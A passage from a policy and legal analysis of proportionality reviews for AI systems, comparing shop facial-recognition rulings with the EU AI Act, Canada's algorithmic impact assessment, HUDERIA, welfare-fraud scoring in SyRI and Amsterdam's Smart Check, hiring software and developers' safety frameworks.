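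A dated assessment is the best protection against hindsight for both sides. Kmart's executive explained her reasons in a statement of 30 April 2025, almost five years after the first store switched the system on. She may have remembered them correctly, but Kind could not tell her original reasons from ones that occurred to her later. Kmart could have settled much of this with a two-page note in 2020 that estimated how much fraud the system would catch, gave the grounds for the estimate and explained why the company had rejected a receipt rule. If the system had then caught less fraud than expected, Kmart could have used the note to argue that the estimate had been reasonable at the time.

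### Whether a trial should come first

Foodstuffs could not have learned from any document written before launch how many offenders would stay away from a supermarket with cameras. If a company must show that a system works before using it, but can find that out only by using it, the first company to try will either give up or rely on the supplier's claims.

New Zealand's 2025 biometrics code allows limited trials, so an organisation can gather evidence before it has to show necessity. Foodstuffs ran a similar trial in 2024 while the Privacy Commissioner monitored it.

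The objection to a trial is that it already scans everyone. A shopper scanned in a trial loses as much privacy as she would under a permanent system, and the shop's uncertainty about whether the system would help does not reduce that loss. Kmart called its use of the software in 28 stores a pilot. Kind made some allowance for that when she considered the disappointing results (paragraphs 103 and 136), but not when she considered the scanning itself.

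The difference in scale between a trial and a full rollout is a partial answer. For a chain with 300 stores and 2,000 visitors a day in each, a trial in 10 stores for 180 days would make 3.6 million scans, while a full rollout would make 219 million in its first year. If the trial shows that the system doesn't work and the chain drops it, the trial has prevented about 60 times as many scans in that first year as it made. This assumes that the chain would otherwise have gone ahead everywhere. If the law would have stopped the rollout anyway, the trial has only added 3.6 million scans, and shoppers have lost privacy for information that mainly benefits the chain.

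The arithmetic also fails if nobody is prepared to abandon the system. Kmart had meant to review its system after twelve months in the first store. That period ended in June 2021, and the next stores joined five weeks later. Lockdowns had disrupted the year, but that was a reason to extend the one-store trial, not to add 27 more stores. AENA expanded from three pilot airports to eight on the basis of a September 2023 assessment that, in the AEPD's view, built on the earlier deficient ones. Before a trial starts, the company should write down an end date and a result that would lead it to abandon the system.

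A trial justifies postponing only the questions it can answer. Scanning faces for six months can show whether offenders come back less often, but not whether requiring receipts would have worked. A company can test a receipt requirement without scanning any faces. Kmart could have required proof of purchase in 28 stores in 2020, compared them with 28 others, and turned to facial recognition only if fraud or abuse of staff stayed high.

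The GDPR has no equivalent exemption, and the AEPD expected a full assessment for AENA's pilots as well as for the later phase. A European shop would therefore have to show necessity without any results of its own. It could still use results from other trials, and a well-run trial in one country can spare shoppers elsewhere a second trial if its results are published. Foodstuffs published its evaluation, despite its weaknesses, but the figures from Kmart's 28 stores are blacked out, so other retailers with a refund problem can learn almost nothing from them.

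## What existing reviews of high-impact AI ask

A GDPR impact assessment has to cover whether a system is necessary and proportionate, but it is required only when an organisation uses personal data. Governments and companies have since designed reviews specifically for AI. Most of these examine what could go wrong with a system much more closely than whether anyone needs it.

### How the EU's AI Act classifies a shop's cameras

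The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on the developers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. It bans live facial recognition in public places only for law enforcement, meaning work by the police or on their behalf, so the ban doesn't cover a supermarket looking for customers it has barred.

The supermarket's system is probably high-risk instead. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) put "remote biometric identification" in that class when someone other than the police uses it. The term covers systems that identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a reference database. Telling people about the system does not make them actively involved. Metro passengers are actively involved when they step up to a biometric reader to open a barrier, but not when a camera on the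 station ceiling films them.

One example in the draft could let many shops avoid the high-risk class. It places a camera that looks for banned spectators at a stadium entrance outside that class, because people step in front of it to get in. A shop could install a gate where customers have to stop and face a camera, and then make the same argument, even though it would be checking the same people against the same watchlist as it would without the gate.

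The stadium example is hard to reconcile with another in the same document. A traveller at an automated border gate looks into a camera, which compares her face with her passport photograph. The Commission does not count this as remote identification, but does count it if the gate also checks her against a criminal database, although she stands in the same place and does nothing different. A stadium's list of banned spectators seems much more like the criminal database than the passport.

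AENA's boarding system, which led to Spain's largest data protection fine, would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act either, because passengers registered and then presented themselves to a camera. The GDPR would still apply to it. The European Commission may yet change its examples. Its web page introducing the draft on 19 May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), describes them as open to updating.

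A developer can also take a listed system out of the high-risk class by documenting that it does only a minor task, such as preparing material for a human decision. Facial recognition suppliers might try this, since staff check every alert. They would probably fail, because the Commission says a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does more than prepare material.

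Software that only detects whether a customer has put a product in a basket or a bag uses no biometric data, so it falls outside the biometric part of the list. A shop that chose it over facial recognition would avoid the high-risk duties, so the Act gives shops some reason to prefer the less intrusive tool. But it doesn't require them to compare the two.

### What the developer has to check

The developer of a high-risk system must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design, test the system, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it.

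Developers of systems for most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, carry out this assessment themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that outside assessors currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. Even developers of biometric systems can usually avoid an outside assessor by following the official European standards in full.

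The design of a remote identification system must also ensure that nobody acts on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Foodstuffs North Island had the same rule in its trial, and its staff still approached some people by mistake.

In these checks, the developer mostly takes the aim as given. It writes down an intended purpose, such as recognising banned customers, and tests the system against that. It has to measure accuracy, but an accurate system may still do little to reduce violence in a particular shop. It also has to consider safer designs for its own product, but not whether the buyer would be better off with a guard. It would have difficulty judging that, because it sells to shops it has never visited.

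The amended Act does contain one explicit test of alternatives, which applies to checking a system for bias. Developers and deployers may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as records of ethnicity, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and they must record why. The provision would help with a gap in the New Zealand trial, where Foodstuffs collected no such data. But while the AI Act requires a European chain to justify in writing using sensitive data to check whether its cameras are fair, it leaves the justification for the cameras themselves to the GDPR.

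The Act also lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. A regulator has to approve the testing plan, although its silence can count as approval. People in the test generally have to give informed consent. A shop can't get consent from everyone who walks in, so this route would not allow a trial like the one in New Zealand.

### The deployer's assessment under Article 27

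Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, an online copy of the provision, it applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts:

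- how the deployer will use the system in its work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm happens, including how it will handle complaints.

Suppose a library director wants cameras that recognise known book thieves. She could conscientiously complete all six parts of the review without asking whether the cameras would stop any thieves, or whether magnetic tags would stop the same ones.

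She would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. She doesn't need its approval before switching the cameras on.

Article 27 does not cover an ordinary shop. *Recital 96*, the Act's explanatory text on this point, lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services that private companies provide. A pharmacy chain might count as healthcare, but a supermarket or hardware store almost certainly falls outside the article. So a supermarket chain scanning millions of shoppers would not have to do the assessment, even though a small public library would have to do one for its cameras.

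Under the 2026 amendment, a deployer may now cross-refer to its GDPR assessment or copy parts of it into this one. This saves repetition and could add the GDPR's questions about necessity, which are missing from the six parts, but it would also carry over any weaknesses in the GDPR assessment. If AENA had been covered, it could have copied in the same poor comparison with card readers.

### When the duties start

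The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include remote identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The postponement also covers Article 27.

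Many systems may never have to meet the high-risk duties. If a developer sells the first unit of a model before the start date, the duties apply to that model only after a significant change to its design. For example, if a supplier sells its first copy of a face-matching system in November 2027, a supermarket could install the same system in 2029 without either company taking on the duties. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change, since suppliers update this kind of software often. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

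### Where the EU does require a look at alternatives

The AI Act's rules on police use of facial recognition on recordings are its closest parallel to the shop rulings. To search for a particular suspect, the police must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours of starting, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. Under the Commission's draft, the judge or authority must consider the people, period and area the search covers, and whether less intrusive means could find the suspect.

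The other example is emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from faces, voices or movements. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the exception to what is strictly necessary and tell assessors to ask whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. Assessors must judge this objectively, not by the employer's own "needs".

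That is much stricter than the "reasonably open" standard the Australian tribunal applied to Bunnings. The Commission also limits "safety" to life and health and excludes protecting property from theft or fraud, so a purpose like Kmart's would not qualify.

Customers get less protection than employees. The Commission says a supermarket may not use cameras to track its employees' emotions, but may use them to infer that a customer is about to commit a robbery, as long as it tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards. That use is high-risk, so the developer's checks would apply, but the AI Act itself does not require anyone to ask first whether a less intrusive measure would work.

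### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a person, such as whether to grant a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Departments fill it in when they start designing a system and again before launch, then publish the final version online. By contrast, Fundación Éticas had to go to Spain's transparency council to get AENA's assessment.

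The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. The percentage a project scores puts it in one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. A project that scores 90 points, or 53%, is Level III, "high impact". If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 points for reducing risk, it can reduce the 90 points by 15% to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more thorough peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

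Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer chooses the option with the lowest score. If the department in the example can't answer questions that would have added 6 of its 90 points, it scores 84, or just under 50%, and drops to Level II without reducing any risk. Under Alexy's formula, by contrast, weak evidence about a benefit counts against the measure. Kmart, which had no planning documents, would have gained from the Canadian rule.

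The questionnaire covers the aim by requiring departments to explain why they want to automate a decision, who will benefit, and how well they expect the system to perform. Completed assessments show that departments also have to state whether they considered a non-automated process and why they preferred automation. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the reasons for automation among the challenges it examined.

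But the comparison is between automation and people. A department could truthfully answer that officials would be too slow, without considering whether a simpler program that uses less personal data would be fast enough. A poor answer also doesn't stop the project, because the assessment has no pass mark. The score determines which safeguards the system needs.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the senior official in charge of the programme responsible for the assessment, so the person who wants the system usually answers the questions about it. The highest levels also require approval, from the head of the department at Level III and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV. The directive does not cover private companies.

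### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the United States were among the first to sign. States that join must have ways to identify and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must either apply the same obligations or address the risks in another way, so the convention's obligations may not apply to a shop.

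HUDERIA, a voluntary method for carrying out such assessments, followed in November 2024. An assessor starts by analysing the system's context, which includes deciding whether AI is an appropriate solution to the problem at all. The assessor then consults the people affected, rates the possible harms, and plans how to reduce them.

That early decision is the closest the AI-specific methods come to the shop rulings' question about alternatives, and it comes before an organisation has spent much money. The rating of harms also considers how many people a system affects, as well as how serious, reversible and likely the harm is. This is closer to the Barcelona judges' approach than to *Bridges*, where the court refused to multiply slight intrusions by the number of people affected. But an organisation that uses HUDERIA can go ahead even if the answer is uncomfortable, unless some other law stops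 it.

### Reform in Australia

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved.

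It is arguable whether this duty covers an alert that leads staff to throw someone out. Exclusion from one of several hardware shops may not be significant, while exclusion from the only supermarket in a country town probably is. Even if the duty applies, the organisation only has to describe what it does, not show that the system works or that it considered alternatives. The tribunal had already found Bunnings at fault under the existing rules for leaving facial recognition out of its privacy policy.

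A larger reform, proposed in 2023 by an Attorney-General's Department review, has not become law. It would require any collection or use of personal information to be "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable person. Relevant factors would include whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefit. The government agreed in principle, but left the test out of the Privacy Act amendments parliament passed in 2024.

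The proposal would apply even where people had consented, but not where an organisation relied on one of the listed exceptions for sensitive information, as Bunnings and Kmart did. It would therefore have done less for shoppers than it seems. The review also suggested that less intrusive means should count if they achieved the same ends with comparable costs and benefits, which is closer to Kmart's view of alternatives than to Kind's.

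### The safety frameworks of AI developers

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models review them under their own published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each issued one since 2023 and revised it several times. The details differ, but the company usually defines a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests each new model. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before release, or sometimes before further development.

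Some of these tests compare the model with a less powerful tool. Suppose 100 novices attempt part of a dangerous laboratory procedure with only a search engine, and 5 succeed. Another 100 try it with the model's help, and 8 succeed. The model has added about three successes per hundred people. Barak wanted judges to consider this sort of difference when weighing a measure, but the companies measure it only for harm. Their frameworks do not generally require them to show how much more good the model does than a safer one would.

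This is partly because a general-purpose model has no single aim. One customer may use it to translate letters and another to write software, and the developer can't tell in advance whether a less risky tool would be enough for each of them. Deployers are in a better position to judge that.

The frameworks sometimes consider other products, but in a way that can loosen the safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The reasoning is that holding back adds little safety if the same danger already exists elsewhere. A shop could similarly argue that scanning its customers matters less once the supermarket next door does it.

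Within the company, leadership normally makes the decision. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models must clearly assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

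This could prevent a failure like Kmart's, where staff noticed the missing assessment but the scanning continued. But the people doing these jobs work under the company's management. The outside check comes from the Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the AI Act. It has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026.

### The reviews side by side

In the table, "stated" means that the reviewer has to write something down but doesn't have to test it.

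| Review | Who does it, and when | Aim | Evidence that it works | Alternatives | Balance | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR impact assessment | Deployer, before use | Examined | Examined | Examined | Examined | Data protection regulator, if it intervenes |
| AI Act: developer's risk management and conformity assessment | Developer, before sale (from December 2027 for Annex III uses) | Stated | Accuracy, not results in use | Safer designs of the same product | Remaining risk must be acceptable | Outside assessor for some biometric systems; market regulators afterwards |
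| AI Act: Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers, before first use (from December 2027) | Stated | No | No | No | Nobody in advance |
| AI Act: police searches of recordings for a suspect | Judge or binding authority, before the search or within 48 hours of its start | Examined | Not specifically | Examined | Partly, through strict necessity | The judge or authority |
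| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal department, at design and before launch | Stated | Expected performance | Non-automated process only | No; scores risk | Head of department at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV |
| HUDERIA | Any organisation that adopts it, from the planning stage | Examined | Partly | Whether AI is appropriate | Mostly severity of harm | Nobody under the method itself |
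| Australia's duty on automated decisions | Organisation, in its privacy policy from 10 December 2026 | No | No | No | No | Nobody in advance |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Developer, before release and sometimes during development | No | Measures danger, not benefit | Rarely | Mostly thresholds for risk | Company leadership; in the EU, the Commission |

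## Whether the reasoning carries over to other AI systems

Most of the reviews designed for AI pass quickly over the question on which Kmart lost, whether something less intrusive would do. A reviewer could fill that gap by taking the shop questions to other systems, such as a program that scores benefit claimants for fraud, software that screens job applicants, or a general-purpose model. For this to work, six things have to be true:

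- The four questions are not specific to faces.
- The system has an aim narrow enough to judge it by.
- There is something to compare it with, such as the way people do the job now.
- The deployer can find out enough before launch to answer the questions.
- People can weigh the gain against the harm.
- Someone has the power to refuse.

A shop's watchlist meets most of these conditions, although judges and regulators disagree about the weighing. Other AI systems meet some of the conditions better than a watchlist does and barely meet others.

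### The questions without the faces

Judges applied versions of the four questions to pharmacies and drug laws decades before anyone applied them to cameras. Scholars now also apply them to AI problems that involve no biometric data. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers a rule for protecting an institution from floods of AI-written paperwork. Anyone whose submission would take unusually long to review has to wait, and the wait grows with the extra work. The rule has a proper aim and would keep the workload within bounds. But it is unnecessary wherever a plain limit on submissions would be enough, and it may be excessive for someone with a good reason to send something complicated, who would wait sixteen hours at eight times the normal load.

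*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) uses similar reasoning under discrimination law. When a program's prediction about a person is uncertain, its designers can make it withhold the prediction or show it with a warning. The warning is less restrictive because a loan officer or judge still gets the information. It could still fail the proportionality test if they respond to warnings in a biased way, and only evidence from actual use can show whether they do.

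A sceptic can reply that the shop rulings depended heavily on two special features. The law gives face templates extra protection, and the cameras scanned huge numbers of people who had nothing to do with the crimes. A job applicant, by contrast, has asked the employer to judge her, and a benefit claimant expects the office to check her claim. The Barcelona judges' concern for uninvolved customers has no obvious counterpart in hiring or benefit checks.

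That is a fair limit on the analogy, but Serco lost even though it scanned no bystanders, because ID cards would have served the same purpose. So the questions about suitability and alternatives carry over to other AI systems more easily than the argument about bystanders.

### Welfare-fraud scoring: the SyRI judgment

In 2020, a Dutch court applied much the same test to SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system without cameras that helped public bodies look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies could ask the social affairs minister to link their records for a project. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing and past fines.

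An agency replaced the names in the combined file with codes and compared the file with a risk model. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, and rarer indicators added more. One published example was a claimant who had several lock-up garages and had registered several vehicles in a short time. If the total passed a cut-off, the agency restored the person's identity and sent the case to government analysts, who decided whether to issue a risk report. A risk report meant that someone was worth investigating, not that she had committed fraud. It could stay on a register for two years without her knowing.

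Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on 5 February that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

SyRI did well on the questions that had caused Kmart trouble. Both sides accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and the claimants did not contest the state's estimate that welfare fraud cost between €500 million and €1 billion. They argued that SyRI projects had achieved nothing, but the court said that human rights case law did not require the state to establish effectiveness beforehand, and that SyRI was not unsuitable for its purpose.

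The claimants also proposed an alternative: demanding more proof when people first apply for benefits. The court thought they had not shown that this would deal with enough of the problem (paragraph 6.77). Kind, by comparison, expected Kmart to have explored the alternatives itself. The answer to the same question can depend on who has to supply the evidence.

SyRI failed on the balance mainly because the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, even in court. The state argued that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection, and Bunnings had a similar reason for leaving facial recognition out of its privacy policy. Without this information, the court could not check the state's claims that SyRI was a simple decision tree and that inspectors had validated the indicators. It saw a risk that the model would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, especially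 as the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. It could not tell whether the human check removed that risk, or how someone named in a risk report could defend herself against reasons she didn't know.

The court also objected to how officials had judged necessity. Each body decided only whether its own data were needed, and nobody independent examined the combined file before the minister approved a project. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister could ignore its advice. The state had not carried out impact assessments for individual projects, though there had been only five since the law took effect.

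Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, stress that the SyRI ruling depends on the circumstances of the case and settles little about fraud detection in general. The court held that risk profiles do not automatically violate Article 8, so a government could try again with a model that outsiders could inspect.

### A more open version in Amsterdam

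In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the program scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not on gender, nationality or age. The city disclosed the model to the journalists when they asked for it.

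More than half of the city's investigations found no wrongdoing, so officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. This aim was narrow enough to test. Officials could also compare the program with caseworkers, who already made these choices. The city measured how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged people, and found that they did so more often for women and Dutch nationals than for men and other nationals. The first version of Smart Check had the opposite bias. Nobody in the shop cases appears to have measured how fairly security guards pick people out.

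The city had difficulty finding out enough before launch. After its data scientists adjusted the training data, Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city then ran a pilot from April to July 2023, according to *Researchworthiness*, the program's official entry in the Algorithm Register. On nearly 1,600 real applications, Smart Check flagged more people instead of fewer and was no better than the caseworkers at flagging the right people. It now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

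Careful tests before launch had therefore given the wrong answer. But a welfare office can run a live trial less intrusively than a shop can. Staff have to examine every application anyway, so they can run the program alongside the normal process and keep its scores out of the decision until they know whether it works. A shop trial scans people whom nobody would otherwise have tried to identify.

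In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had asked the city to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That rate is about 300 times the shop's rate in the earlier example, where people on the watchlist accounted for 100 of a million entries, or 0.01%.

The council has a better argument, which is that each mistake by Smart Check could have done more harm, although it would have scored far fewer people than a supermarket's cameras scan. A shopper whom the software does not match loses very little, but an applicant whom the program wrongly flags may wait longer for money she needs for rent, and investigators may visit her home unannounced.

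The council could object but had no power to refuse. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, 20 months after the council's letter. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to a process that had its own biases. This is a weakness of reviewing only new systems, because the existing process continues by default however badly it performs. A reviewer can reduce the problem by judging the existing process on the same measures. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

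Outside Europe, South Africa's High Court also found the automated vetting for a social relief grant unconstitutional, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed. The system determined who was eligible, so a mistake could deny someone the grant, not merely start an investigation.

### Screening job applicants

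Employers use software to rank or reject applicants before a recruiter reads their applications. An employer might say it wants to find people who will do the job well, but the software often predicts something easier to record, such as how long employees stay.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) analyze this example in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Suppose the software correctly predicts that people with a certain work history tend to leave jobs early. An employer might conclude that an applicant with that history lacks diligence and reject her. Evidence about past employees gives some support to the prediction but not to the conclusion about her character, since she may have left earlier jobs because the hours were bad.

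Mukundan and colleagues conclude that if a claimed benefit depends on an inference about a person, it should count in a proportionality assessment only as far as the evidence supports that inference. Alexy's formula also discounts weakly supported benefits, but Mukundan and colleagues specify that the evidence must support the inference itself. On that basis, an employer with excellent data on retention still could not count identifying diligent people as a benefit.

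People can misinterpret an accurate prediction. Suppose that, among people with equally good schooling, each extra point on an aptitude test goes with 2 extra points of job performance. Each extra point of schooling quality adds 3 points of performance, and people who score one point higher on the test have, on average, had schooling that was half a point better. A model that uses only test scores will associate each test point with 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 points of performance. Its predictions may be good, but 1.5 of those 3.5 points come from schooling. An employer who reads a low score as a lack of ability blames the applicant for the effects of her schooling.

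Employers also have trouble testing the software, because they see how well people do the job only if they hire them. If a company has always rejected applicants without degrees, its records can't show how well they would have done. The company could get some evidence by interviewing a random sample of the applicants the software ranks low, without telling the interviewers the ranking. If many of these applicants do well, the software is rejecting good people. The trial would take staff time but wouldn't disadvantage the applicants.

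An accurate program can have little advantage over the alternatives. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, 200 of them would do the work well, and a recruiter has time to read 100 applications. If she reads 100 at random, she can expect to find 20 good candidates. If software chooses the 100 and doubles that number to 40, the company still needs only ten. The software's benefit is then the difference between the best ten of 40 and the best ten of 20, which may be large for surgeons and tiny for shelf stackers.

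Mukundan and colleagues caution that interviews and work samples need supporting evidence too. An employer therefore has to compare one imperfect method with another, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers, and may find the software fairer.

American discrimination law also considers alternatives. An employer should not use a method if it could find a less discriminatory one that performs comparably without causing undue hardship. This is close to Kmart's position that an alternative must be equally effective. However, *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the people bringing these claims usually have to prove them, with less money, less expertise and little knowledge of the model. Australia's rule that a company must justify its own belief would suit rejected applicants much better, since most of them can't examine the software.

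The number of employers that use the same product also matters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies, must defend itself against claims that it screened people out in breach of California law. The court has not yet decided whether the claims are true. If ten employers rely on one program and it misjudges an applicant, all ten may reject her, whereas ten recruiters would probably make different mistakes. Facewatch's shared watchlist creates the same problem for anyone wrongly accused by one shop. An employer that reviews only its own use would miss this, so part of the review has to take place at the supplier.

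Employers can normally start using hiring software without approval from anyone outside the company. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, which are a useful check on one kind of harm. But software that picks applicants at random could pass such an audit, so passing doesn't show that a tool is useful.

### Releasing a general-purpose model or agent

A general-purpose model, or an agent that uses one to carry out tasks on other people's websites, fits the test least well because it has no single aim. No reviewer could show that a milder alternative would be enough for an aim as vague as "being useful", or examine thousands of separate aims before release.

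A deployer can still test a particular use. In an experiment that Mukundan and colleagues cite, researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. People using AI chatbots identified the conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. For a health service considering such a chatbot, this is both a test of suitability and a comparison with an alternative. The result applies to the models and people in that experiment. Newer models might do better, but the health service could repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use.

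Reviewing a model one use at a time leaves out harm to people who never use it. A shop can put up a sign to warn everyone its cameras scan, and shoppers can sometimes go elsewhere. But someone who loses her savings to a fraudster's AI-written messages may never have heard of the model. She had no chance to consent or stay away, and a review of the hospitals and banks that use the model would not cover her.

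A developer can still compare alternatives, such as releasing a less capable version, restricting access to selected users, keeping the model's weights private, or waiting until its safeguards improve. It could estimate what each option would add to the good and bad uses already possible with its previous model. But the same skill, such as finding flaws in software, may make an agent both useful and dangerous, so a less risky version may also be less useful. Someone then has to weigh the lost usefulness against the reduced risk.

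Alexy's formula gives an odd answer when a model has a small chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe. The harm is serious (4), but the evidence for it is only "not evidently false" (¼). The everyday benefits are moderate (2) and well proved (1). The release therefore passes, since (4 × ¼) ÷ (2 × 1) = ½, which is below 1. It would pass whether the catastrophe killed a hundred people or a hundred million, because the scale for harm stops at 4. Discounting weak evidence makes sense when a shop claims a benefit that it cannot demonstrate, but it favours whoever is taking the risk when the evidence concerns a harm that nobody has seen yet.

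Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity, apply proportionality differently in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They ask which safety tests a regulator may require from developers of general-purpose models. They consider a test suitable if it reveals enough about a particular risk, which means it must reflect real conditions, detect changes in ability, concern that risk and meet scientific standards. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. Regulators then weigh the information a test provides against its burden.

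Their example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find unknown flaws in software. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that points the model to the code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably poses little risk of this kind. Success is only a weak sign of danger, so the regulator could then move to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or to CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and appears to cost the most. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate.

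Mougan and colleagues weigh the burden on the developer, such as computing costs and interference with its business. The regulator imposes that burden, so the proportionality test protects the company, whereas in the shop cases the company imposed the burden and the test protected its visitors. Both uses are legitimate, but a regulator could make every safety test proportionate for the developer without deciding whether the benefits of releasing the model justify the risk to strangers.

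### Thresholds, cost-benefit analysis and bans

Many researchers who work on the most capable models prefer risk thresholds, which are limits that a developer may not cross whatever the benefit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for involving many groups in setting these thresholds and including a margin of safety in case the risk estimates are wrong. Thresholds avoid the trouble with Alexy's scale because no benefit, however certain, can justify an intolerable harm.

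Thresholds for individual risks can miss a model's overall risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that methods for judging overall risk remain underdeveloped. Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of disaster from any one cause, and a model has five independent possible causes at 0.9% each. It passes every check, but the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 4.4%. Thresholds also don't help much with a system like Smart Check, which can be pointless and unfair without being catastrophic.

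Cost-benefit analysis adds up the expected gains and losses of each option and favours the one with the best total. Some developers combine it with thresholds. Under its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta will stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot reduce. Below that level, it will consider both risks and benefits.

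Adding up totals includes gains that a review centred on intrusion can easily neglect, but the result depends heavily on the estimates. Amsterdam projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year. At that rate the project would have recovered its €535,000 cost in under three months, so a cost-benefit analysis would have strongly favoured it. The pilot gave little reason to believe the projection. A total can also look good because many people gain a little while a few lose a great deal. The question about alternatives gives those few some protection, because the reviewer has to consider whether the same gain was available without harming them.

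Others want to ban certain uses altogether. Pulitzer Center reports that Amnesty International, the Dutch digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart and some welfare recipients oppose any use of AI by public bodies for decisions like those in social services. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions. De Zwart thinks the city chose the wrong problem, and suggests using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

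His suggestion shows that banning a technique can also block beneficial uses. The same kind of model could get people money instead of putting them under suspicion, although it would still need their data. A ban works better when nearly every use would fail for the same reason. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools is a reasonable example, because the AI Act's explanatory text cites the technology's scientific weaknesses. Parliament in effect settled the question of suitability for everybody, rather than leaving it to employers, who would probably each decide it in their own favour.

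A regulator can use all of these. Thresholds suit rare, severe harms that a model could cause anywhere. The four questions suit particular uses with a stated purpose. A ban makes sense when the questions would almost always lead to the same answer, since it saves the effort of asking them each time.

### One test, two verdicts

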